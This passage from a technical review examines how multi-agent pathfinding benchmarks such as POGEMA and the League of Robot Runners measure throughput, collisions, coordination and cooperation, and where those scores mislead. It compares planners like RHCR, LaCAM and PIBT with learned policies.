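RHCR, the only planner in the table, had the highest average throughput at every team size, though MATS-LP tied with it at 64 agents. RHCR's throughput per agent fell by about 18%, from 1.57/64 = 0.0245 to 5.13/256 = 0.0200, so an agent needed about 41 timesteps per goal with 64 agents and 50 with 256. The distances to the goals were similar, so most of the extra nine timesteps must come from the other agents. The last agents added even less than the average suggests, since the first 64 completed 1.57 goals per timestep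 but going from 192 to 256 raised the total by only 0.91.

Throughput had almost stopped rising with IQL and VDN, and the last 64 agents added 0.05 goals per timestep with IQL and 0.04 with VDN. IQL's lack of a team objective doesn't seem to explain this, because VDN's agents train on a team value and levelled off just as sharply.

Even 256 agents fill only a small part of a city tile. In the League of Robot Runners, sponsored by Amazon Robotics, agents occupy up to 97.7% of the free cells. In the 2023 edition, described by Jiang and colleagues, the organisers ran teams' planners on ten hidden problems. A team's score on each problem was its throughput divided by the highest throughput any participant achieved. Jiang and colleagues won with a total of 9.755 out of 10, against 9.502 for the runner-up.

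These scores compare planners with each other, not with the map's maximum possible throughput. A score of 1 means only that no other team did better. On a map with 800 agents in 819 free cells, the winners scored 0.806, so another team's throughput was 24% higher.

In 2024, the competition also let teams decide which agent takes which task. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* gives the number of tasks completed on that same map by its own planner, which a coding agent wrote, and by the top two entries in the combined track. Because the runs had different lengths, the table shows tasks per timestep for the winning team, No Man's Sky, and for the coding agent's planner.

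| Agents | Free cells occupied | Timesteps | Tasks, No Man's Sky | Tasks per timestep, No Man's Sky | Tasks per timestep, coding agent's planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 600 | 645 | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| 200 | 24% | 600 | 1,208 | 2.01 | 2.26 |
| 400 | 49% | 800 | 2,384 | 2.98 | 3.31 |
| 700 | 85% | 1,000 | 2,611 | 2.61 | 2.79 |
| 800 | 98% | 2,000 | 3,151 | 1.58 | 2.13 |

Completed tasks increase down the table only because the crowded runs are longer. Throughput peaks at 400 agents for both planners and then falls. With 800 agents, only 19 cells are empty. An agent can enter a cell only if the cell is empty or its occupant is leaving, so every move depends on a chain of agents that ends at one of those 19 cells, except when agents rotate in a ring.

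The coding agent's planner loses less throughput than the winner's as the map fills up. It completes 7% more tasks than the winner's with 700 agents and 35% more with 800. The drop in throughput at high density therefore depends partly on the planner, although no planner in the test avoided it.

Jiang and colleagues exploited the fall by switching off some of the agents in their best configuration for three of their ten problem settings. They list finding the best number of agents as an open problem. Throughput per agent would penalise a team for leaving robots idle in order to complete more tasks, if the idle robots still count in N.

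The decline can be abrupt, as it is with Choe's policy. At each timestep, a neural network scores the possible moves for every cell of the map, and repeated adjustments then reduce the number of agents heading for the same cell. Each agent picks its most probable move, and the simulator blocks colliding moves. The table compares the policy's throughput in a warehouse of 33 by 57 cells with that of PIBT using learned traffic costs, which steer agents away from busy areas.

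| Agents | Choe's policy, 144 rounds | Choe's policy, more rounds | PIBT with learned traffic costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 9.50 | 9.53 | 7.97 |
| 800 | 4.49 | 6.86 | 7.37 |
| 900 | 2.07 | 5.23 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 1.12 | 3.51 | 5.59 |

With 144 rounds, adding 300 agents to a team of 700 cut throughput by 88%. Choe attributes this to agents competing for the same cells, which form linked groups. In a large group, the rounds run out before the agents settle who goes where. The largest group averaged about four agents in training, but 676 in the warehouse with 1,000 agents. Extra rounds (between 288 and 4,608, depending on team size) recovered part of the loss, which supports this explanation. Throughput for PIBT with traffic costs declined much more gradually on the same map, so the map alone cannot explain the drop.

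### What a throughput figure mixes together

Throughput depends on how long agents take to reach each goal, which depends on where the goals are, which routes the agents take, how often they have to wait, and whether the planner finishes its computation in time.

Distance is the easiest to separate out. Choe calculated how many tasks each agent would complete on shortest paths with no other agents on the map, and compared this with the number it completed among 10,000 agents. Agents completed an average of 97% of the calculated number in a parcel-sorting centre, but 62% on a map of Berlin. The shortfall includes both waiting and detours, which this comparison doesn't separate.

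**Task assignment.** *GRAND* (Gaber, Alharbi and colleagues, 2025) compares four rules for assigning tasks to agents, all using the same planner, a version of PIBT that takes traffic into account. Every task has two stops, such as a pickup and a delivery. In the paper's own method, a trained network sets the share of free agents that each region of the warehouse should have. One optimisation step then calculates how many agents should move between regions, and another matches individual agents to tasks.

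Gaber and colleagues use "throughput" to mean the total number of tasks completed in a run of 10,000 one-second timesteps. The table shows their totals for 200 agents converted to tasks per timestep.

| Assignment rule | Tasks per timestep | Seconds to first stop | Seconds from first to second stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple greedy rule | 1.70 | 32.6 | 86.9 |
| Winner of the 2024 scheduling track | 1.88 | 16.1 | 88.5 |
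| Shortest total distance to first stops | 1.98 | 10.2 | 90.6 |
| GRAND | 2.08 | 24.0 | 70.9 |

The formula N/τ fits these figures well. GRAND's agents needed 94.9 seconds per task, and 200/94.9 is 2.11, close to the measured 2.08. The rule that minimises distance got agents to their first stop soonest, but those agents then took the longest to finish. GRAND sent agents further at the start and saved more time later.

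GRAND's throughput was about 10% higher than the competition winner's on two medium-sized warehouses and 4.3% higher on the largest. In the run with 200 agents, GRAND also had 20% fewer conflicts. Gaber and colleagues count a conflict whenever the planner cannot give an agent its preferred move, so these are not collisions. The rule for resolving conflicts stayed the same, so conflicts fell because the tasks spread the agents out better, not because the agents got better at giving way.

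Assignment can also raise throughput in a less useful way. In the 2024 competition, the planner chose from a pool that held 1.5 tasks per agent at the start, and no rule required it to assign the oldest tasks first. Since a short task counts as much as a long one, a planner could improve its score by leaving the long ones in the pool. This is not possible in POGEMA, where each agent receives its next goal automatically.

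**Conflict resolution.** *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) changes the order in which agents plan. Its planner finds paths one agent at a time, much like Silver's Cooperative A*. It tries several orders, picks the most promising one and plans again a few timesteps later. When a trained network proposed the orders, throughput was on average 25% higher than with random orders. The network tended to give priority to agents in congested areas, and the planner sent some other agents away from those areas. This gain comes from better choices about which agents give way, so it is closer to what "cooperation" usually means than GRAND's gain is.

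A plan that reduces delay now can cause congestion later. WPPL, the planner of Jiang and colleagues, improves a PIBT plan by lowering its estimated sum of costs. The estimate assumes that agents can take their shortest paths once the planning window ends, so it ignores any later congestion. Without guidance steering agents away from congestion, WPPL had lower throughput than PIBT on four of the competition's problem settings. In Choe's tests with 10,000 agents in a warehouse, PIBT completed 19.1 goals per timestep on its own and 27.5 with routes that took congestion into account.

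A slow planner can lose throughput even if its plans are excellent. In the main track of the 2023 competition, if a planner took more than a second, its agents could not move until it finished. Other tests set a time limit for each planning call, with similar effects. Choe gave RHCR ten seconds per call on a map of 64 by 64 cells with 600 agents. RHCR hit the limit in 46 to 49 of about 51 calls per run and completed only 0.89 goals per timestep, while PIBT, a simple rule, completed 7.82. RHCR led POGEMA's city-tile comparison, but it could rarely plan in time for a team this large.

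## Collision counts and what they leave out

When agents get in each other's way, makespan and throughput reflect only the time they lose. Researchers use collision counts to measure the interference itself. But they apply the word "collision" to several different events, and in most tests of learned policies the agents never actually collide.

### What researchers count

A planner outputs a list of paths, which anyone can check for collisions before any agent moves. One collision makes the plan invalid, so the count matters mainly inside planners such as LNS2, which repair colliding paths until the count is zero.

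Grid simulators usually prevent collisions, so researchers can count only blocked moves. Counting actual collisions requires real robots or a simulator that lets agents overlap. Learned policies produce many blocked moves because nothing stops two neighbours from choosing the same cell. *Work Smarter Not Harder*, a 2024 paper on training such policies by imitation, therefore treats a collision shield as necessary for running them.

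The count also depends on what the researcher treats as one collision. If four agents try to enter the same empty cell, that can be counted as one contested cell, four blocked moves or six colliding pairs. *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Prioritized Communication Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) counts only vertex conflicts between agents, where agents try to enter the same cell, and lists collisions with obstacles separately. A count of vertex conflicts misses agents that try to trade places. In the corridor, A and B meet with cell 3 between them, so both try to enter it. If the corridor had six cells, they would meet in neighbouring cells and keep trying to trade places for ever, and the count would stay at zero.

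### How POGEMA's shield works

As Skrynnik and colleagues describe it, POGEMA's basic shield works as follows at each timestep.

1. Every agent picks a move or a wait, without knowing what the others have picked.
2. An agent that picked an obstacle or a cell off the map stays put.
3. If two or more agents picked the same cell, all of them stay put. The same applies to two agents that try to trade places.
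4. An agent that stays put may be standing in a cell that another agent was about to enter. That agent then has to stay put as well, and so on down the line.
5. The remaining agents move simultaneously.

Because of the fourth step, one clash can block a whole queue. If ten agents are queued behind A and all try to move forward, A's failure to enter cell 3 blocks all ten.

POGEMA's default collision setting, "priority", lets the competing agent with the highest index number enter the cell while the others stay where they are, according to the documentation page *Collision Systems*. The strict rule is called "block_both", and a third setting, "soft", lets agents overlap freely.

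The documentation of the "soft" setting contradicts the benchmark paper. Skrynnik and colleagues used "soft" in all their experiments, but they write that the simulator replaced every colliding action with a wait. Their results fit the wait rule better. Follower's paths were within 1% of the shortest when an agent had a city map to itself, but on small, shared puzzle maps it completed only 59% as many goals as RHCR. If agents could have passed through each other, other agents would hardly have slowed Follower down.

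### Turning a count into a score

Longer runs with more agents give more opportunities for collisions, so researchers divide the count by some measure of the run's size. Li, Chen and colleagues divide by the makespan:

collision rate = collisions between agents / makespan

The experiments with the PICO policy used grids of 20 by 20 cells with a limit of 256 timesteps, and averaged results over 100 random problems per setting. The comparison policies included PRIMAL, an early learned policy trained partly by imitation. The table shows PRIMAL's results with eight agents.

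| Cells with obstacles | Collisions between agents | Makespan | Collision rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.94 | 34.9 | 0.06 | 93% |
| 10% | 3.02 | 62.7 | 0.05 | 90% |
| 20% | 3.03 | 148.6 | 0.02 | 48% |
| 30% | 5.98 | 234.2 | 0.03 | 15% |

From the first row to the last, collisions triple and most runs begin to fail, but the collision rate halves. Failed runs last until the time limit, so once a stuck team stops colliding, its collision rate falls with each remaining timestep.

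POGEMA's coordination score also divides by the number of agents:

coordination = 1 − collisions / (agents × episode length)

The denominator is the total number of moves and waits the agents choose, and the score also counts collisions with obstacles. If the episode length is the number of timesteps the run lasted, the score has the same weakness as PICO's rate. Two agents with six collisions score 0.70 if they finish in 10 timesteps, and 0.98 if they get stuck and wait until timestep 128 without colliding again.

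The two formulas can rank the same policies differently. The next table applies both formulas to PICO's hardest setting, with 64 agents and obstacles in 30% of the cells. DHC is a learned policy whose agents exchange messages. The coordination scores are calculated from the collision counts that Li, Chen and colleagues report, with each collision counted once.

| Policy | Collisions between agents | Collisions with obstacles | Collision rate | Coordination score | Success rate |
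|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICO | 591.1 | 130.3 | 2.31 | 0.956 | 0% |
| DHC | 622.6 | 145.9 | 2.43 | 0.953 | 0% |
| PRIMAL | 634.7 | 26.1 | 2.48 | 0.960 | 0% |

PICO has the best collision rate, but PRIMAL has the best coordination score because it runs into obstacles much less often. All three policies score above 0.95, although none solved any problems. A run has 16,384 agent-steps, so 700 collisions lower the score by only about 0.04.

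Dividing the collision count by the number of agents does not remove the effect of crowding. On an empty grid, PICO had about 0.003 collisions per agent-step with 8 agents and 0.015 with 64, where each agent has nine times as many others to run into. An average collision rate over several team sizes therefore depends heavily on how many large teams it includes.

### Pushing and standing still

The corridor example shows what the coordination score rewards. Suppose A and B have 128 timesteps, the limit POGEMA sets for one-shot runs on its small maps. If both keep trying to enter cell 3, each moves forward once and the shield then blocks both in each of the remaining 127 timesteps, for a total of 254 blocked moves in 256 agent-steps.

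| Behaviour | Goals reached | Score if every blocked move counts | Score if each clash counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan, B uses the bay | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both push for cell 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Both stand still | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Skrynnik and colleagues' definition leaves it unclear which of the last two columns applies. They describe a collision as two or more agents trying to enter one cell, which suggests counting each clash once. But they divide by the number of agent-steps, which suits a count of blocked moves, because the score then runs exactly from 0 to 1. For the two agents pushing in the corridor, the choice changes the score by 0.5.

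Letting one agent through would barely help the pushing pair. B would take cell 3 at timestep 2, and from then on A and B would try to swap cells, so the shield would block 253 moves instead of 254.

If no agent ever moves, the collision count is zero, the same as for the best plan. Agents can also avoid blocked moves by moving back and forth without getting anywhere, and this happens in practice. In the first version of POGEMA, released in 2022, Skrynnik and colleagues tested a simple method in which each agent searches for its own path at every timestep and treats the other agents as fixed obstacles. With 32 agents on maps of 32 by 32 cells, it solved 12% of the problems. Agents often got caught moving between the same few cells. When the researchers made an agent that was doing this wait with a probability of 50%, the method solved 94%. Moving back and forth between free cells adds nothing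 to the collision count, so this behavior would not have shown up in the count.

The count can also differ between two runs in which every agent makes the same journey. Suppose two queues of ten agents stand to the left and right of a room's one-cell exit, and the simulator always lets the right-hand queue go first. The right-hand agents leave one per timestep while the left-hand agents keep trying to move forward, so the shield blocks 100 moves in ten timesteps. The left-hand queue then leaves in another ten. The team has used the door's full capacity, but its coordination score is 1 − 100/400 = 0.75, assuming no further collisions. If the left-hand agents had waited instead, every agent's position at each timestep would have been unchanged, and the score would have been 1.

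Under the strict rule, the two agents at the front of the queues would block each other forever. Whether pushing does harm therefore depends on the simulator as well as the policy.

### Which methods collide in POGEMA

Skrynnik and colleagues counted collisions on random maps and mazes of about 20 by 20 cells, with 8 to 64 agents. In one-shot runs, MAMBA and VDN had the most collisions and DCC had the fewest among the methods they plotted. In lifelong runs, all the general-purpose learning methods did poorly, and MAMBA was again the worst. ASwitcher and LSwitcher had the lowest counts. Both alternate between a planning component and a learned one, and have to reconstruct the map from what the agents see. Collision totals were higher in lifelong runs, mainly because they are twice as long and never end early.

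The researchers left out LaCAM, RHCR and SCRIMP. LaCAM and RHCR plan paths without collisions, so the shield has nothing to block and their score is 1 whether the plan is good or bad. SCRIMP's built-in tie-breaking settles conflicts before the moves reach POGEMA. The score therefore depends on where conflicts are resolved, since the same agents could move in the same way and get a lower score if that tie-breaking ran in the simulator.

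MATS-LP has a smaller advantage of the same kind. It masks moves into obstacles, removing them from the options before choosing, so its agents never hit a wall. Skrynnik and colleagues point out that other methods could adopt the mask. This would raise their scores without making the agents better at getting past each other, except that an agent might choose a useful move instead of wasting a timestep on the wall.

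ASwitcher had few collisions, but its throughput was lower than Follower's. On the random and maze maps, it was in the group behind Follower and MATS-LP, which had the highest throughput of the methods without a central planner. On city tiles with 256 agents, it completed 3.80 goals per timestep, compared with 4.81 for Follower.

Skrynnik and colleagues attribute DCC's low collision count to communication between its agents. But MAMBA's agents also exchange messages, and MAMBA was among the worst in both settings, so communication alone does not explain the difference.

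An experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues isolates the effect of how agents are given priority. Their method, PICO, learns from a planner which agents should have the right of way. In its training data, an agent has high priority if the planner moves it along a shortest path, and low priority if the planner makes it wait or take a detour. During a run, nearby agents form clusters around a high-priority agent, which collects their messages and sends a combined message back. The researchers also tested a version with the same clusters but a hand-written priority rule, based on how much of its journey each agent had left.

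With 16 agents, PICO's learned priorities cut collisions between agents by about half or more at every obstacle density, for example from 9.7 to 4.0 per run with 10% obstacles. With 64 agents, the reduction was only 5–20%. PICO had trained with eight agents, so unfamiliar crowding may explain part of the difference. The comparison supports the idea that agents collide less when they have learned which of them should go first, at least in small teams.

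### Shields that find another move

POGEMA's shield can only stop agents. *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (2024) introduced CS-PIBT (collision shielding with PIBT), a shield that can also choose other moves for them. Ordinary PIBT ranks an agent's possible moves by their distance to the goal. CS-PIBT ranks them by the learned policy's probabilities, either from highest to lowest or by random draws weighted by those probabilities. PIBT then assigns the agents' next cells in order of priority. The shield can always find a valid step because agents can't collide if they all wait.

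This uses more of what the policy has learned. *PRIMAL3* (2026) points out that a shield that receives only one action from each agent discards the agent's preferences among the alternatives. It also argues that a shield should keep track of priorities from one timestep to the next. Otherwise, an agent that has just won cell 3 in the corridor could lose the right of way before it reaches the bay.

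According to *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), recent studies found that the CS-PIBT shield improves learned policies substantially compared with shields that simply stop one of the agents. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) tested five learned policies and found that CS-PIBT often helped, in some cases a great deal, but that one policy, MAPF-GPT-85M, did worse with it on mazes with few agents. The paper attributes this to the shield making agents carry out moves that do not match what the policy experienced in training. A comparison between policies may therefore come out differently with and without the shield.

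With CS-PIBT, no collisions reach the simulator, however good or bad the policy is. Suppose the policies of A and B always prefer the shortest path. CS-PIBT then receives the same rankings as ordinary PIBT and gets stuck in the same way, with A in cell 4 and B in cell 5. The pair's coordination score rises from 0.01 to 1, but neither agent reaches its goal.

*Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) handles such cases by detecting repeated arrangements of the agents instead of collisions. When CS-PIBT proposes an arrangement that has already occurred, the method temporarily forbids one of the moves that would produce it and reruns the policy and the shield to get a different step.

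Researchers also disagree about whether the coordination still comes from the individual agents. *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* and *Work Smarter Not Harder* call CS-PIBT decentralized, because only agents in conflict have to communicate. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* describes the same procedure as centralized. This distinction matters less on a sparse map, where conflicts involve a few neighbours. *Decentralized Master-Mind* notes that on a crowded map the agents can form a single large conflict group, and then one procedure settles the moves of most of the team.

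One could still count the conflicts among the agents' first choices, before the shield changes them. This raw count measures how well the choices fit together without the shield, but training with a shield gives a policy little incentive to keep it low. *GAMBIT* (2026), which trains policies for robots that move continuously instead of from cell to cell, adds an incentive by penalising the policy whenever the shield overrides its choice. Without this penalty, the shield's interventions can weaken the signal from which the policy learns to coordinate.

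An override is different from a collision, however. Suppose an agent has parked on its goal in a narrow passage, and a second agent with higher priority needs to get through. Under POGEMA's basic rule, the second agent's attempt to enter the occupied cell is a blocked move and lowers the score. CS-PIBT instead overrides the parked agent's choice to stay and moves it aside so the second agent can pass.

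## How the POGEMA benchmark computes a cooperation score

Collision counts don't measure whether an agent leaves its goal to let another through. POGEMA has a separate score, called "cooperation", for how well agents deal with each other in tight spaces. It is one of six scores in the version of the benchmark that Skrynnik and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

### Six map sets and six scores

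Skrynnik and colleagues ran every method on the same six sets of maps.

| Map set | Size in cells | Maps | Agents | One-shot runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17×17 to 21×21 | 128 | 8 to 64 | 768 |
| Mazes | 17×17 to 21×21 | 128 | 8 to 64 | 768 |
| Warehouse | 33×46 | 1 | 32 to 192 | 768 |
| City tiles | 64×64 | 128 | 64 to 256 | 512 |
| Puzzles | 5×5 | 16 | 2, 3 or 4 | 480 |
| Cities | 256×256 | 8 | 1 | 80 |

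A program generates the random maps and mazes, and the researchers made the puzzles by hand. A random generator picks the starts and goals on every map. Each of the 16 puzzles is run with three team sizes and ten random draws for each, which gives the 480 runs.

Each score uses only some of these maps.

| Score | Maps | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Random, mazes | The team's result with the best method's result |
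| Out-of-distribution | City tiles | The team's result with the best method's result |
| Cooperation | Puzzles | The team's result with the best method's result |
| Coordination | Random, mazes | Collisions with the number of moves and waits chosen |
| Scalability | Warehouse | Growth in computing time with growth in team size |
| Pathfinding | Cities | The length of a lone agent's path with the shortest path |

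The paper prints the pathfinding formula upside down, dividing the length of the agent's path by the length of the shortest one. An agent that takes 360 steps when the shortest path takes 180 therefore scores 2, and an agent on the shortest path scores 1. According to the accompanying text, paths closer to the optimum should score higher, and the chart of results only goes up to 100, so the researchers probably plotted the inverse. *RAILGUN* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which presents a learned planner that chooses a move for each cell of the map, prints the formula the same way round.

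### The formula

For one-shot runs, the cooperation score is

cooperation = S<sub>best</sub> / S, or 0 if any agent fails to reach its goal

where S is the method's sum of costs and S<sub>best</sub> is the lowest sum of costs among all the methods tested, as Tang and colleagues define it. For lifelong runs, it is

cooperation = throughput / throughput<sub>best</sub>

In the corridor example, the best plan has a sum of costs of 11 and scores 1. If the agents waste time and their sum is 13, they score 0.85. The score is the same whichever agent uses the bay. If B enters the bay, lets A through and then never comes out, the pair scores 0. They would also score 0 if both kept trying to enter cell 3 until time ran out, so the score doesn't reflect that B made room for A.

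In the lifelong corridor, two agents that take turns using the bay score 1. If the same agent gives way every time, the pair scores 0.83 because its throughput is lower.

Skrynnik and colleagues point out that the cooperation score uses the same formula as the performance and out-of-distribution scores, applied to different maps. They compute the cooperation score on puzzles, whose patterns are meant to "mandate the cooperation" between agents. They also describe the mazes as having long one-cell corridors that require a high level of cooperation, but results on the mazes count towards performance, so agents that cooperate in a maze can raise the performance score instead.

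### The puzzle results

The table shows the one-shot results over the 480 puzzle runs, each limited to 128 timesteps. The last column is LaCAM's average sum of costs divided by each method's.

| Method | Runs solved | Average sum of costs | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaCAM | 100% | 20.84 | 1.00 |
| SCRIMP | 85% | 77.86 | 0.27 |
| DCC | 74% | 93.50 | 0.22 |
| QPLEX | 51% | 234.79 | 0.09 |
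| IQL | 47% | 250.03 | 0.08 |
| VDN | 45% | 242.42 | 0.09 |
| MAMBA | 40% | 173.60 | 0.12 |
| QMIX | 35% | 253.28 | 0.08 |

SCRIMP and DCC, which were designed for pathfinding, solved far more puzzles than the five general-purpose methods. IQL, which has no team objective, solved about as many as VDN and more than QMIX, although both of those have one. Training for a team objective therefore did not reliably raise the number of puzzles solved.

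In lifelong runs, the agents had 256 timesteps.

| Method | Throughput | Ratio to RHCR |
|---|---|---|
| RHCR | 0.538 | 1.00 |
| MATS-LP | 0.394 | 0.73 |
| Follower | 0.319 | 0.59 |
| QMIX | 0.228 | 0.42 |
| QPLEX | 0.217 | 0.40 |
| LSwitcher | 0.206 | 0.38 |
| ASwitcher | 0.164 | 0.30 |
| VDN | 0.144 | 0.27 |
| MAMBA | 0.133 | 0.25 |
| IQL | 0.125 | 0.23 |

RHCR's agents completed about 138 goals per run, and IQL's about 32. The lifelong score doesn't set failures to zero, so a team can score points without any agent giving way. In the corridor, A can keep collecting goals on its own side of B as long as they are randomly placed there. Once each agent's goal is on the far side of the other, both are stuck for the rest of the run if neither makes room. A low throughput on the puzzles may therefore mean that the agents were slow throughout or that they did well until they blocked each other.

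### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

Unsolved problems score zero, which suggests that the one-shot formula applies to each run separately and that the cooperation score is the average of those ratios. The ratios in the one-shot table instead divide one average by another, which can give a very different result. SCRIMP's ratio of averages is 20.84/77.86, or about 0.27, but its average ratio could be as high as 0.85.

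The difference comes from the failed runs. Tang and colleagues give an average sum of costs of about 4,080 for IQL on the warehouse map with 32 agents, where it solved no instances. That is almost exactly 32 times the 128-timestep limit, so stranded agents seem to be counted at the time limit. On the puzzles, a run in which four agents are stuck can have a sum of costs of up to 512, about as much as 25 average LaCAM runs combined, but it adds only a single zero to an average of ratios.

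If LaCAM's plan costs 20.84 in every run and all of SCRIMP's solved runs cost the same, SCRIMP's overall average of 77.86 fits several quite different situations.

| Average cost of SCRIMP's failed runs | Cost of each solved run | Ratio of averages | Average of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 56.3 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 300 | 38.7 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 401 | 20.8 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

When SCRIMP finds a solution, it is as good as LaCAM's in the bottom row but has 2.7 times the cost in the top row. The ratio of averages cannot distinguish these cases because it mixes the quality of the solved runs with the cost of the failures.

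The choice also affects which general-purpose method ranks as most cooperative. QPLEX solved the most puzzles (51%). MAMBA had the lowest average sum of costs but solved only 40%, possibly because fewer of its agents were stranded in failed runs. MAMBA therefore leads by the ratio of averages. By the average of ratios, QPLEX can score at most 0.51 and MAMBA at most 0.40, and their order depends on the sums of costs for the puzzles each solved.

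The paper's main text names MAMBA as the best of the general-purpose methods on cooperation in one-shot runs, but the appendix puts QMIX ahead of QPLEX, VDN, IQL and "even MAMBA". However, in the table beside the appendix's claim, QMIX has the lowest success rate and the highest sum of costs of all the methods.

The sentence about QMIX comes from an earlier version of the paper, where it appeared next to different puzzle results that Skrynnik and colleagues reported.

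| Method | Runs solved, earlier version | Runs solved, ICLR version |
|---|---|---|
| LaCAM | 96% | 100% |
| SCRIMP | 82% | 85% |
| DCC | 72% | 74% |
| QMIX | 53% | 35% |
| MAMBA | 39% | 40% |
| QPLEX | 33% | 51% |
| IQL | 27% | 47% |
| VDN | 11% | 45% |

QMIX did solve the most puzzles of the general-purpose methods in the earlier version, so the researchers probably updated the table without changing the sentence. This part of the ranking is also unstable, as VDN went from 11% to 45%, and QMIX and QPLEX changed places. The ICLR version describes a search for better training settings for these methods, which may account for the changes. If so, a gap of 10 or 20 percentage points between two general-purpose methods may come from how well the researchers tuned them rather than how the methods handle cooperation.

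### Scores that change when another method joins

Because S<sub>best</sub> and throughput<sub>best</sub> come from the methods in the comparison, a method's score can change even when its behaviour stays the same. If a new planner reached a throughput of 0.6 on the puzzles, MATS-LP's ratio would fall from 0.73 to 0.66.

Between the earlier version of the paper and the ICLR version, DCC's average sum of costs on the puzzles fell from 96.33 to 93.50, a slight improvement within the margin of error. LaCAM's average fell from 36.29 to 20.84, largely because it no longer failed any runs. DCC's ratio of averages therefore fell from 0.38 to 0.22.

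If the score is an average of ratios, adding a new method can reverse the order of two others. The table gives the sum of costs for three invented methods on two problems. X scores higher than Y when they are the only methods compared, but lower when Z is included.

| Method | Cost on problem 1 | Cost on problem 2 | Score without Z | Score with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
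| Y | 50 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Z | 10 | 200 | | 0.55 |

Z halves the best cost on problem 1, where X was ahead, and leaves the best cost on problem 2 unchanged. X's average cost is still lower than Y's. Such reversals are less likely in the one-shot puzzle results, because LaCAM probably already has the best or nearly the best plan in most runs. They are more likely in the lifelong results, because RHCR plans only a limited time ahead and its throughput may be some way below the best possible.

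Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same best results. The sums of costs, success rates and throughputs behind the scores do not depend on those results.

### What the puzzles can show

The main argument for the score is that agents on a 5 by 5 map have few ways to avoid each other. On a large open map, a policy can do well by steering around other agents, but when agents meet in a narrow passage, one has to back up or step aside.

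LaCAM solved all 480 runs, so every run has a solution and any failure is due to the method being tested. Unsolved runs score zero, which also penalises teams whose agents stop on their goals and block others. This penalty is appropriate if the score is meant to measure whether agents make room for each other.

Delays affect the score more here because the journeys are short. LaCAM's average sum of costs is about seven timesteps per agent. A single unnecessary wait by one agent lowers the score by nearly 5%, but would barely change it on a city tile.

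Methods that perform similarly on other maps can also differ on the puzzles. MATS-LP and Follower were within 6% of each other on the city tiles at every team size, but on the puzzles MATS-LP's throughput was 24% higher. Skrynnik and colleagues attribute this to MATS-LP's tree search, which simulates what the other agents will do. This is plausible, since predicting a neighbour's moves should help more in a narrow passage than on a street with room to go round.

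### Small teams and other reasons for failure

Starts and goals are random, so not every puzzle run requires an agent to make room. Suppose A and B start at opposite ends of the corridor and their goals are two different cells drawn from the corridor and its bay. In 10 of the 30 possible draws, the agents have to change places, and one must use the bay to let the other past. In the other 20, each can follow its own shortest path with at most a short wait. Some of the 35% of puzzle runs that QMIX solved may have been easy in this way. Counting only runs in which some agent has to leave its shortest path would be a stricter test, but the published averages combine all runs.

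The teams are also small, with two to four agents, so long queues don't form and large groups never have to agree on a direction of travel. Skrynnik and colleagues describe a view of 11 by 11 cells as common for learned policies, and an agent with that view always sees every other agent on a 5 by 5 map. The puzzles therefore can't test whether agents would make room for another agent they can't yet see, which matters in a warehouse aisle.

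A method can also fail on the puzzles for reasons that have little to do with other agents. Skrynnik and colleagues trained the general-purpose methods on mazes of about 16 by 16 cells with eight agents, so a 5 by 5 map with three agents is unfamiliar to them. As a result, these methods' cooperation scores partly measure how well they handle new kinds of maps, which the out-of-distribution score is meant to measure. Some of the learned policies also wander when they are alone on a city map, and a policy that can't reliably find its own goal will lose points on the puzzles too.

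RAILGUN may be a similar case. Tang and colleagues trained it on 32 by 32 mazes. They list five of POGEMA's six scores on which it beats most of the other methods in one-shot runs, leaving out cooperation. That could mean RAILGUN is worse at getting agents past each other than at other things. But its network needs a minimum input size, so a 5 by 5 puzzle must be padded with extra cells, which could lower the score by itself.

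The margins of error are probably too narrow as well. Skrynnik and colleagues give SCRIMP's success rate as 85% plus or minus 3 percentage points, the margin that 480 independent runs would give. But the runs share only 16 maps, and a policy that fails at a difficult doorway will tend to fail there again with other starts and goals. A different set of 16 maps could therefore change the results by more than 3 points.

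LaCAM and RHCR, the methods with the highest cooperation scores, are central planners, so the score measures the quality of the joint plan in a tight space, not the agents' tendency to give way.

Some later papers test large teams and long queues on POGEMA but leave out the puzzles, the small maps on which the benchmark computes cooperation. *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares learned policies on POGEMA's random maps, mazes, warehouse and city tiles, with up to 256 agents, and *Decentralized Master-Mind* uses the same four map sets.

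## Learned policies and planners compared on the same scores

On POGEMA's puzzles, the planners LaCAM and RHCR did better than every learned policy. Planners and learned policies differ in what they know, who makes the decisions, how long they compute and which maps they trained on. Any one of these differences can lower a score, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the policies cooperate poorly.

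### Differences other than cooperation

The table groups the methods that Skrynnik and colleagues tested by what each has to work with, and adds the policy by Choe.

| Methods | Who decides | Knowledge of other agents | Map of obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaCAM, RHCR | one planner for the team | all positions and goals | yes |
| Choe's policy | one network for the team | all positions and goals | yes |
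| SCRIMP, DCC, MAMBA | each agent | nearby agents, plus messages | yes |
| Follower, MATS-LP, IQL, VDN, QMIX, QPLEX | each agent | nearby agents | yes |
| ASwitcher, LSwitcher | each agent | nearby agents | no |

A central planner can keep one agent out of a long one-lane corridor until another has come through from the far end. An agent that sees only five cells in each direction may enter while another agent, still out of view, is coming the other way. If a third agent follows the first one in, the first can't back out until the third does. The team loses time even if every agent makes room as soon as it sees a reason to.

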